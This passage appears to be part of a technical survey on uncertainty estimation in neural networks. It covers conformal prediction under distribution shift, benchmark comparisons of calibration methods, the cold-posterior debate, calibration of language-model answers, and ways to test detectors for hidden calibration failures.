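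*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops ways to measure, though not bound, how far a method with average coverage falls short of conditional coverage. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) studies structured data that are not exchangeable and finds no existing method with near-conditional guarantees for such data.

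### When the source of the data changes

Suppose a detector's prediction sets cover 94% of day frames and 74% of night frames. If a fifth of the calibration frames are night frames, average coverage is $0.8 \times 94\% + 0.2 \times 74\% = 90\%$. In winter, half of the frames are night frames, and coverage drops to 84%. The proof of coverage assumes that a new frame's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. This assumption fails in winter because night frames tend to have higher scores. It also fails when an attacker alters the new frame.

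*Weighted* conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), corrects for a change in the mix of inputs. Each calibration score counts in proportion to how much more common its input has become. Night frames went from 20% to 50%, a weight of 2.5, and day frames from 80% to 50%, a weight of 0.625. The threshold is then the point below which 90% of the total weight lies, where the new input's own weight counts as an infinitely high score. This restores 90% coverage on average over the winter frames, under three conditions:

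- The chance of each label given the input must stay the same. If annotators begin to count riders of electric scooters as cyclists, the weights don't help.
- The weights must be correct. For images, an engineer has to estimate them, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.
- Every kind of new input must have been possible in the calibration data. If no calibration frame could show fog, no weighting can represent it.

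*Adaptive* methods need none of these conditions, but they need to learn the right answer after each prediction. In the rule that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the method starts with a miss rate $\alpha_1$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next set larger. If $\alpha_t$ falls to 0 the method outputs every label, and if it reaches 1 the method outputs none. These extremes keep $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ steps then gives

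$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$, the miss rate over 10,000 steps is within about 1 percentage point of the target for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

The proof requires so little because the guarantee is weak. A method that repeatedly outputs every label nine times and then an empty set once also has a long-run coverage of 90%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) analyses what a method gives up to meet such a target. A method held to a fixed rate may have to miss an answer that it would have included if it were free to cover every time. Adaptive methods also need feedback, which limits where they apply. An electricity company can check its forecast of tomorrow's demand a day later, but nobody labels a car's camera frames as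 it drives.

### Guarantees for language-model answers

Conformal prediction works for a language model answering multiple-choice questions as it does for any classifier. Each option is scored using the model's probability for it, and the prediction set contains the right option for 90% of questions from the same source. Free text is harder because there are too many possible answers to list.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove doubtful claims from an answer instead of adding alternatives. For each calibration question, the model writes an answer, a program splits it into claims and gives each a confidence, and annotators mark each claim true or false. In the simplest version, a question's score is the highest confidence of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is again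 the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the method deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80 and an answer contains four claims with confidences 0.98, 0.91, 0.75 and 0.40, only the first two stay in the answer. The claims that stay are all true exactly when no false claim has a confidence above 0.80, that is, when the new question's score is at most the threshold. This happens with probability at least 90%, by the ranking argument. The confidences do not have to be calibrated, and they can come from the model or from another program.

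The 90% refers to whole answers, averaged over questions like those in the calibration set, not to the probability that a particular claim is true. The guarantee would hold even if the answers were right about every famous person and wrong about every obscure one, as long as obscure people account for no more than a tenth of the questions. An answer with no claims left counts as a success, so an inaccurate model meets the target by having most of its text removed. Claims count as true if the annotators accepted them, even mistakenly.

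Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a chatbot, because users ask about new events and choose their next question after reading the last answer. A developer who calibrates on encyclopedia questions has no guarantee for medical ones. After updating the model, the developer has to score the calibration questions again and label the new answers.

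## Benchmark experiments on uncertainty estimators

A benchmark runs several networks or estimators on the same data and scores them with the same measures. It can cover networks that no theorem describes and conditions where the assumptions of a conformal guarantee fail. Its results apply directly only to the networks and data in the comparison.

### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

The comparison by Guo and colleagues covered 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. They also varied one feature of a network at a time to look for causes of overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, deeper and wider ResNets had a higher ECE, even where their error was lower. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and speeds up training, also raised the ECE of a six-layer network. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the ECE well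 past the point where accuracy was best.

In one experiment, a 110-layer ResNet's log loss on test images got worse late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who trains for accuracy alone would therefore keep training and end up with worse probabilities.

Guo and colleagues then compared six ways to correct the confidence after training. Temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image combinations. It didn't give the lowest in any of the four text combinations, but it was usually close. *Matrix scaling*, a much more flexible method, multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant to each. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, which Guo's group fitted on only 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images. It raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%.

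All these tests used new examples from the same source as the training data.

### What happens to calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven estimators in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using data that they made progressively less like the training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. In the Criteo dataset, which has 37 million records of whether someone clicked on an online advertisement, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

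Each cell in the table gives the median ECE followed by the 75th percentile, both in percent, over the altered versions of each dataset. The ensembles had ten members.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
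| Deep ensemble | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |
| Variational network | 6.4 / 18.7 | – | 25.4 / 25.4 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6 / 29.2 | 7.1 / 12.3 | 10.0 / 13.6 |
| Variational, last layer only | 13.5 / 27.5 | 10.6 / 14.8 | 12.7 / 16.2 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortion increased. On the advertising data it was worse than no correction. A temperature fitted to clean data is a single fixed number, so it can't compensate for an error that grows with the shift.

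Ensembles performed best on badly distorted images, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit. Dropout had a slightly lower median ECE on CIFAR-10, but its upper figure was 17.4%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble. On the advertising data, dropout had the lowest ECE, but the ensemble had a slightly better median Brier score (0.366, compared with 0.373).

On CIFAR-10, the methods with randomness only in the last layer did about as badly as plain softmax. This is consistent with Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem that an uncertain last layer keeps confidence below 1 far from the data. The theorem concerns inputs that move away from the data without limit, whereas a blurred photograph still has pixels in the normal range. Confidence below 1 can also be far too high for the network's accuracy on blurred photographs.

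The ranking of methods on small datasets was misleading. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the variational network had the worst accuracy on unaltered test images but by far the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or shifted sideways. Ovadia's group found the same method hard to get working on ImageNet and on text, and it did very badly on the advertising data.

They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Any answer about an unknown class is wrong, so a good estimator should give it low confidence. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

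### Architecture and size

Guo's results suggested that as networks became larger and more accurate, their calibration would keep getting worse. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this in 2021 with 180 image classifiers from 16 families on 79 test sets, most of them distorted versions of ImageNet. Two families without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and also among the best calibrated. (A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image.)

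Within most families, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE on normal images, but they were usually better calibrated under strong distortion. The families also differed in ways that size didn't explain. At the same accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, whatever the size of the BiT network.

The amount of training data didn't explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECEs of one small version were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. This leaves architecture as the likely cause, but the model families also differed in their training recipes, and Minderer's group only speculate that convolutions play a role.

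Ovadia and colleagues compared estimators on one architecture and found that good calibration on normal data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues qualified this conclusion by finding that good calibration did carry over when they compared architectures. Calibration on normal data can therefore help an engineer predict calibration on shifted data when choosing between network families, but it helps much less when choosing between ways to correct one network.

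Minderer's group then asked whether calibration differences of this size matter in practice. They considered a network that can decline to answer at a fixed cost, as when a hospital passes a scan to a doctor. One BiT network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The more accurate network had the lower total cost at every abstention rate up to 70%. The group found the same for the other families they studied. Real costs can be more complicated than in this example.

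### Networks that are not confident enough

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones and found that the recent ones were *under*confident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

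The recent networks became less accurate on distorted images, but their expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Hekler and colleagues attribute this to distortion lowering accuracy more than confidence, which adds to an overconfident network's calibration error but cancels some of an underconfident network's error, so the underconfident network appears better calibrated.

Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.86 on clean images, so it is 9 points underconfident. On distorted images, its confidence falls to 0.67 and its accuracy to 0.66, so the gap is only 1 point. Correcting the network on clean images raises its average confidence there to 0.86. If its confidence on distorted images rises to 0.76 as a result, it is 10 points overconfident on them, and the correction has made its calibration under shift much worse.

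The numbers in this example are invented, but Hekler's group measured the same effect in EVA. At the two highest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. The three other correction methods they tried also raised it. The uncorrected network's low ECE was therefore partly luck, since it depended on how much underconfidence there was for the shift to cancel.

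The ImageNet results didn't hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks, the opposite of what one would expect from Minderer's ranking. When Hekler's group distorted the skin photographs, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including the recent ones. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from earlier training on huge numbers of similar images rather than from the networks' design.

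Six networks are a small sample for claims about a generation of models, and they differed in architecture, training data and training method. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. The breast dataset has only 780 images, so a calibration error measured on part of it is imprecise.

### Shifts that occur naturally

Blur and noise are easy to generate, but in practice data more often change because a hospital buys a new scanner or someone moves a camera. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested such changes on eight tasks, with images that included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, chest X-rays from a different patient population and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained 420 networks, some from random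 weights and some from *foundation models*, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. They used one of five training losses for each network, then applied up to ten correction methods.

In Roschewitz's experiments, networks that started from foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift, whichever correction was applied. A further test indicated that this was due to their pretraining rather than their size. Minderer's group found that, within one model family, more pretraining made no difference to calibration. These findings are compatible because Roschewitz mainly compares networks with and without foundation-model pretraining.

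The most useful correction for a single network was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out images used for temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues found that about one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough to improve calibration under shift, even for medical images. The correction worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data, but it often made calibration on normal data worse.

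A likely reason is that textures belong to none of the classes, so including them favours a higher temperature and lower confidence everywhere. That helps under shift, where most networks are overconfident, but hurts where the confidence was already right. This would also explain why the textures often made calibration worse for ensembles, since averaging several networks already lowers confidence. Roschewitz's group got the best ensemble calibration under shift by scaling each member separately before averaging, while scaling the average was better for normal data.

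An engineer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up in the probabilities under ordinary conditions to improve them under unusual ones, and measurements on ordinary data cannot settle that. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study, examines distribution shift in foundation models for satellite and other geographic data.

These are natural shifts, but they come from archived datasets. None of the comparisons above follows a deployed network over time. There is little evidence from systems in daily use, and it is hard to collect. If a hospital sends only low-confidence scans to a doctor, for example, nobody checks the high-confidence ones, so the records contain few of the confident mistakes that matter most.

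### The dispute over sharpened posteriors

Some experiments test a theory as well as compare methods. A Bayesian neural network should predict best when it averages over the true posterior, so researchers have worked hard to approximate that posterior better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) questioned whether this is the right goal in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They noted that, as of early 2020, nobody had publicly reported using a Bayesian neural network in industry.

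They sampled weights from the distribution

$$p_T(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\bigl(-U(\theta)/T\bigr), \qquad U(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta) - \log p(\theta).$$

At $T=1$ this is the Bayesian posterior. A smaller $T$ gives a sharper distribution, called a *cold posterior*. $T$ changes the distribution over weights, whereas the temperature in temperature scaling divides the logits of a trained network.

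Cooling has the same effect as counting each observation $1/T$ times and raising the prior to the power $1/T$. In the one-weight model used earlier for dropout, the posterior variance after $n$ observations becomes $T/(n+1)$. With 100 observations and $T=0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 0.10, about the same as 10,000 real observations would give without cooling. On Bayesian principles, understating the uncertainty this way should make predictions worse.

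Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks predicted better when the posterior's temperature $T$ was lowered below 1. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss improved greatly for $T$ below 0.1, and the Brier score and ECE also improved. At $T=1$, the Bayesian average was worse than a single ordinary network. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best values of $T$ were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

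Earlier papers had used cold posteriors with little comment. Wenzel's group lists four studies that sampled with $T$ from 0.2 down to below 0.001. In one of them, the cooling came from a programming mistake. Several papers on variational inference had also given the Kullback–Leibler term of the ELBO a weight below 1, in one case as low as 0.00001. A method with such a weight no longer targets the posterior, which weakens the Bayesian argument for it.

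The fault could lie in the sampling, the prior or the likelihood, which is the assumed probability of the labels given the weights. To check the sampling, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the model and its prior. On small networks, their sampler then agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and $T=1$ was best. The posterior behaved as predicted when the theory's assumptions held, which makes a faulty sampler less likely and a wrong prior or likelihood more likely.

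Izmailov and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), used much more computation to approximate the posterior and reached a different conclusion. With the same kinds of network on the same two tasks, the Bayesian average at $T=1$ outperformed both ordinary training and deep ensembles, including an ensemble of 50 networks. They then reran Wenzel's code and found that cooling no longer helped when they turned off *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image.

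Augmentation causes trouble because the likelihood in Bayes' rule must reflect how much evidence each example provides. Ten crops of one photograph carry more information than a single view but less than ten separate photographs, and the usual likelihood doesn't account for this. One study on Wenzel's list had defended a $T$ of 0.2 on roughly these grounds, as a way to count each augmented image five times.

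This explanation may be incomplete. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work in which other researchers built a likelihood that does account for augmentation, and cooling still helped. It also notes that priors fitted to data seem to weaken the effect in small networks and strengthen it in large ones, and that the conditions that produce the effect are hard to pin down. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites several rival explanations:

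- **Curated labels.** If a dataset keeps only images on which annotators agree, its labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. Each one is then stronger evidence, and some sharpening is justified.
- **The prior.** Bell curves over the weights are convenient, but they may favour functions that are much less certain than the right answer.
- **Underfitting.** The posterior at $T=1$ may fit the training data too loosely, and cooling makes it fit more closely.

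All of these attribute the fault to the model's assumptions, not to Bayes' rule. But an engineer who uses a Bayesian network has to choose a prior and a likelihood, and the standard choices can give worse probabilities than an ordinary network. Izmailov's group also suggest that cooling may still help under distribution shift, even where it isn't needed on normal data. People most want Bayesian uncertainty under shift, and good results at $T=1$ on normal data don't establish that it works there.

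### Ensembles compared with larger networks

Ensembles did well in nearly every comparison above, but an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network. Ovadia and colleagues therefore trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters in each layer. Under medium or strong distortion, these were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. The group concluded that the ensemble's advantage doesn't come only from its size.

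According to Dern and colleagues, Abe and colleagues found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a single, suitably wider network can match an ensemble's predictions. If so, the disagreement among an ensemble's members contains no information about uncertainty that a larger network lacks.

Ovadia's experiment tested whether extra width helps at all, whereas Abe's group looked for a single network that performs as well as the ensemble and then compared the two. Ovadia's wide network was also much smaller than the ensemble of ten, because doubling the filters gives most layers twice as many inputs and outputs and so roughly quadruples the number of weights. The result from Abe's group therefore doesn't imply that any larger network will perform as well as an ensemble. For an engineer who already has a good training recipe, training five copies and averaging their predictions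 may be the easier way to get the improvement.

Roschewitz's group built each ensemble from three networks drawn at random from those already trained. They compared the ensembles with their individual members but not with a larger network, so the results don't show whether a larger network would do as well.

### Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

These comparisons score the final probabilities, so they don't test whether an estimator separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 gets the same score whether the image is ambiguous or the network has never seen anything like it. Sicking and colleagues classify softmax outputs as mainly measuring aleatoric uncertainty, and dropout and ensembles as mainly measuring epistemic uncertainty, but this classification follows from how the methods work rather than from a measurement.

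A direct test would have to change one kind of uncertainty and hold the other fixed. Adding training examples should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged, while adding noise to the labels should raise the aleatoric estimate. Evidential networks failed the first test in Shen and colleagues' experiments. A test on real photographs would also need many independent labels per photograph to measure how ambiguous each one is.

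### Scoring the confidence of language models

Guo's and Ovadia's text experiments used small classifiers with a fixed list of labels. OpenAI measured the calibration of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions and found that it got worse after reinforcement learning. Answers in both formats are easy to check. Free-text answers are harder to score because a person or a program must first decide whether each one is right, and mistakes in that decision look like calibration errors.

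Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9 and 90 of them are right. If the grader rejects one in ten right answers because the wording differs from the reference, the measured accuracy is 81%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears 9 points overconfident. Grading errors can also hide overconfidence. If only 80 answers are right but the grader accepts those and half of the 20 wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 90%, which matches the model's confidence.

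Random grading errors affect all estimators about equally, but systematic ones can change their ranking. A grader that tends to accept long answers will inflate the score of any estimator whose confidence rises with answer length, even if length is unrelated to correctness.

Ambiguous questions cause a related problem. If asked when the Second World War ended, a model could reasonably answer May 1945, for Europe, or September 1945, for Japan's formal surrender. A model that has learned both dates might give each half the time. An estimator that measures how much repeated answers differ would then report high uncertainty, as if the model were guessing. If the benchmark lists only one date, half of these answers count as wrong, which appears to confirm the estimate. The uncertainty comes from the question, so more training on history would not remove it. To distinguish ambiguity from a gap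 in what the model has learned, a benchmark has to record every acceptable answer or mark the question as ambiguous.

### What a benchmark ranking can support

A ranking depends on the measure. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

*Uncertainty* depends only on how often each outcome occurs. *Resolution* is high when the estimator separates cases with different outcomes. *Reliability* is a calibration error, so lower is better. Of the two invented detectors from the start, the one that always reports 0.7 scores $0.21 - 0 + 0 = 0.21$, and the informative one scores $0.21 - 0.21 + 0.115 = 0.115$. The informative detector has the better total despite its worse reliability. The same trade-off appeared in the advertising data, where the ensemble lost resolution faster than any other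 method as the shift grew but stayed comparatively reliable.

Minderer and colleagues found that, among BiT networks after temperature scaling, the more accurate ones had either a higher or a lower ECE depending on the number of bins. They usually sorted 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. In a bin where the true accuracy is 0.8, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by 2 percentage points, about as much as many of the ECEs they were comparing. This chance error is smaller for more accurate networks, so using many bins biases the comparison in their favor. Minderer's group therefore compared accuracy and calibration together and checked their conclusions with the Brier score and log loss.

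Benchmark scores also depend on tuning. Ovadia's group used an automatic search to tune every estimator, except on ImageNet. To get the variational method to work on CIFAR-10, they also applied it to only one layer in each block, removed batch normalization and changed the activation function. Its score therefore reflects those changes as well as the method. Roschewitz and colleagues instead fixed the strength of each training loss across all eight tasks, because an engineer can't tune a network on shifted data that haven't arrived yet. Their scores are probably closer to what a new user would get, but fixed settings would put a method that needs careful tuning at a disadvantage.

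Averages hide the cases in which a method fails. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, dropout has a lower median ECE than the ensemble but does clearly worse on the worst quarter of distortions. None of these summary figures would reveal a similar failure on some of the people or scenes within one test set. A hospital that chooses the estimator with the best average over eight tasks still doesn't know how the estimator performs on its own scanner, or on a group of patients who make up 2% of its records. It needs labelled examples from both to find out.

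## Tests that search for failures

Testers have to search deliberately for the groups of inputs that a benchmark average hides. Sicking and colleagues divide this work into four levels, from broad checks to tests for particular weaknesses.

### Four levels of tests

Technical tests check the estimator as a piece of software. A tester might feed it an invalid input, such as a negative uncertainty from an earlier network in the same system, or run it on a large dataset to see whether it is sometimes too slow. Global tests measure average quality over whole datasets. These can include inputs unlike the training data, such as blurred images or streets with sheep. Most benchmark comparisons are global tests.

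Subset tests examine chosen groups of inputs, and point-wise tests examine single inputs, including the worst cases. Complementary tests include any other check, such as whether confidence is equally reliable for different groups of people. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives an example, though from a tree-based model rather than a deep network. The model's mean confidence was between 56% and 58% in all 12 demographic groups, but its accuracy ranged from 44% to 55%.

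An estimator that fails the global tests is usually not worth testing further. Sicking and colleagues consider passing them necessary but not sufficient, because many uses depend on what happens in individual situations. They offer the four levels as practical guidance and report no experiment on whether this plan finds more faults than another.

### A calibrated detector with a dangerous weakness

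Much of their guide concerns cars that must detect pedestrians. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians in a set of labelled frames, each with confidence 0.9, and 900 of the reports are right, so the ECE is zero. The table below, which uses invented numbers, divides the reports by distance and by how much of the person is visible.

| Correct reports | Fully visible | Partly hidden | All |
|---|---|---|---|
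| Near | 564 of 600 (94%) | 138 of 150 (92%) | 702 of 750 (94%) |
| Far | 138 of 150 (92%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 198 of 250 (79%) |
| All | 702 of 750 (94%) | 198 of 250 (79%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The detector is slightly underconfident in three of the four groups and overconfident by 30 percentage points about people who are both far away and partly hidden. A tester who looks only at distance, or only at visibility, finds a gap of 11 points. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it would give all 1,000 reports the same new confidence.

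In real traffic, occlusion and distance tend to occur together. In a public set of driving scenes, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) found that hidden pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and visible ones 13.2 metres. The detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of the visible ones. These figures measure misses rather than calibration, but they matter for testing confidence because the detector gives no confidence score for a person it never reports. A test that starts from the detector's reports therefore leaves out its worst failures.

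### Worst cases and tail measures

The simplest tests at the third level reuse the data from the global tests. The tester sorts the scores of individual predictions and studies the worst, instead of averaging them all. The log loss is one suitable score, and for numerical predictions another is the error divided by the network's predicted standard deviation.

A *tail measure* summarises the worst scores in this list. The *expected tail loss* is the average score of, for example, the worst 1% of predictions. Suppose detectors A and B each make 1,000 two-class predictions and get 900 right. A's confidence is always 0.9. B's confidence is 0.93 when it is right, 0.88 for 90 of its mistakes and 0.999 for the other ten. Both have an average log loss of 0.325, but the average over the worst 1% is 2.3 for A and 6.9 for B.

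Those ten predictions barely affect the ECE. Lowering their confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 would change B's mean confidence by only 0.001, and so change the ECE by at most 0.001.

Even a perfectly calibrated network can have a bad tail. If it makes 10,000 predictions with confidence 0.999, about ten will be wrong, each with a log loss of 6.9. B, however, is miscalibrated, because it gave 0.999 only to wrong answers.

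### Why ECE is a poor guide for a search

An automated search tries one input after another and needs a score to determine whether the network did worse on the latest input than on the last. Log loss can be computed for each labelled input. ECE is computed over a set of predictions, so a search using it would have to collect a local sample at each step or keep a record of recent inputs.

Even then, ECE can improve when the search finds a failure. Suppose a bin contains 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 96 are right, a gap of 6 points. If the search adds a new mistake with confidence 0.9, accuracy in the bin falls to about 95% and the gap shrinks to about 5 points, which lowers the ECE.

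A search for high log loss may keep returning to ambiguous frames, because log loss does not separate mistakes from miscalibration. If the correct probability is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5, the log loss is still 0.69 whatever the label. The tester can use log loss to find a suspicious region, then collect new labelled examples from that region and measure calibration on them.

### Groups and scenes that people can describe

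Testers can also vary one meaningful property of the input, such as a pedestrian's distance, and measure how confidence and accuracy change. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99%. The detectors performed worse as less of the person was visible. Confidence can also fall with occlusion, as it should, but testers of calibration need to check whether it falls as fast as accuracy.

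*Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) proposes a measure that groups predictions by a chosen property instead of by confidence, then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy as ECE does. In one of its examples, the ECE is 0.74%, while the error measured this way is 2.04%.

The same approach works for language models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) sorted answers to 22,267 queries by how well known their subjects were, and found that confident errors were concentrated among the obscure subjects.

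In a simulator, a tester can move a pedestrian away from the car and leave everything else unchanged. But varying one property at a time explores few combinations. In the invented table, a tester who starts with a near, visible pedestrian and changes only the distance reaches a group with 92% accuracy. Changing only the visibility reaches another group with 92%, so neither test reaches the group with 60%.

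Simulated pictures also differ from real ones. The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes ways to use imperfect simulators under explicit assumptions, but notes that these methods don't provide a general confidence score for simulation results.

Experts can curate test scenes that combine several difficulties. They collect records of past crashes, or scenes such as a car leaving a dark tunnel in bright sunlight, and programs can generate more from probabilities that the experts choose. The collection is limited to dangers that somebody thought of or that have already happened. Because such scenes are rare on the road, a failure rate measured on the collection is a poor estimate of the rate on the road.

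### Automated search

Programs can search for groups of inputs that nobody has named and on which a network does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as learning rules that pick out such groups when the network performs well overall. The search needs held-out labelled data, because a deep network makes too few mistakes on its training data for the search to learn from.

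In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for groups of inputs on which a network is poorly calibrated. For each labelled example, they subtract the predicted probability from the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The average difference is negative where the network is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. They then train a second network to arrange the inputs so that the average differences among neighbouring examples are as far from zero as possible. A penalty stops neighbourhoods from shrinking to single examples, where the difference would mostly be chance.

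On artificial data with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the errors cancelled out in the global measurement, but the search recovered the hidden pattern with a correlation of 0.95.

They then tested 12 language models, none of which had been trained to act as an assistant, on four benchmarks. The search divided the badly calibrated inputs into an overconfident and an underconfident region. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worse region than overall. That region contained 41% of the test examples on average.

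Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured these errors on examples the search had not used, which guards against patterns that fit only noise. Reporting the worse of two regions still biases the figure slightly upwards. The penalty on small neighbourhoods also favours broad regions, so the results don't show that the method would find a rare group such as distant, hidden pedestrians.

Other searches create new inputs. *SimFusion* (2026) tests driving systems by combining a fast, rough simulator with a slow, detailed one. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search using the detailed simulator alone. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) changes the parts of an input that matter most to the network's decision and uncovers varied failures. Both look for wrong behaviour rather than wrong confidence. *SimFusion* also compares its method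 with other searches, so it doesn't show how much better searching is than random sampling.

The score that guides a search limits what it can find. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) tests networks on inputs whose correct answers are unknown. One of its options is to search for inputs on which the network is uncertain, as measured by a large spread in its predictions under Monte Carlo dropout. A confident mistake has a small spread, so this search would tend to miss the failures that matter most to someone relying on the network's confidence.

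Scores based on how unusual an input is have a different weakness. They find mistakes far from the training data but understate uncertainty near the boundary between two classes, according to *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which therefore combines both kinds of score.

Repeated sampling can also fail in language models. *The Alignment Paradox* repeated ten times each question on which a model had made a confident error. In the models with later training, 68.4% of these errors recurred with the same invented name, so a search for disagreement among answers would miss them.

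### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Adversarial attacks also search for failures, and most try to change the network's answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that small changes to images can disturb the network's confidence without changing the predicted labels. Accuracy stays the same, but the network can become more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

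This weakness appeared in plain softmax, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline uncertain inputs. Ensembles resisted the attack better than single networks but were still vulnerable. The attacker must know the right answers or guess them well, which makes the attack harder to carry out on a large scale.

A network's confidence can become wrong while its labels stay the same, and monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal this. A car that consults its other sensors when confidence is low would then consult them for the wrong frames. A robustness test that checks only whether the label changes would also miss the problem, so testers have to search for failures of confidence separately.

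### What a run of passes excludes

Suppose a test finds no failures at all. To interpret this, the tester first has to define a failure for a single input, because calibration is a property of groups. One definition is a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.99. If each input independently has a probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance is 5%:

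$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson limit for zero failures. After 3,000 passes, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about 3 million passes. For a car that meets 200 pedestrians a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a failure every five days on average.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would require a prior.

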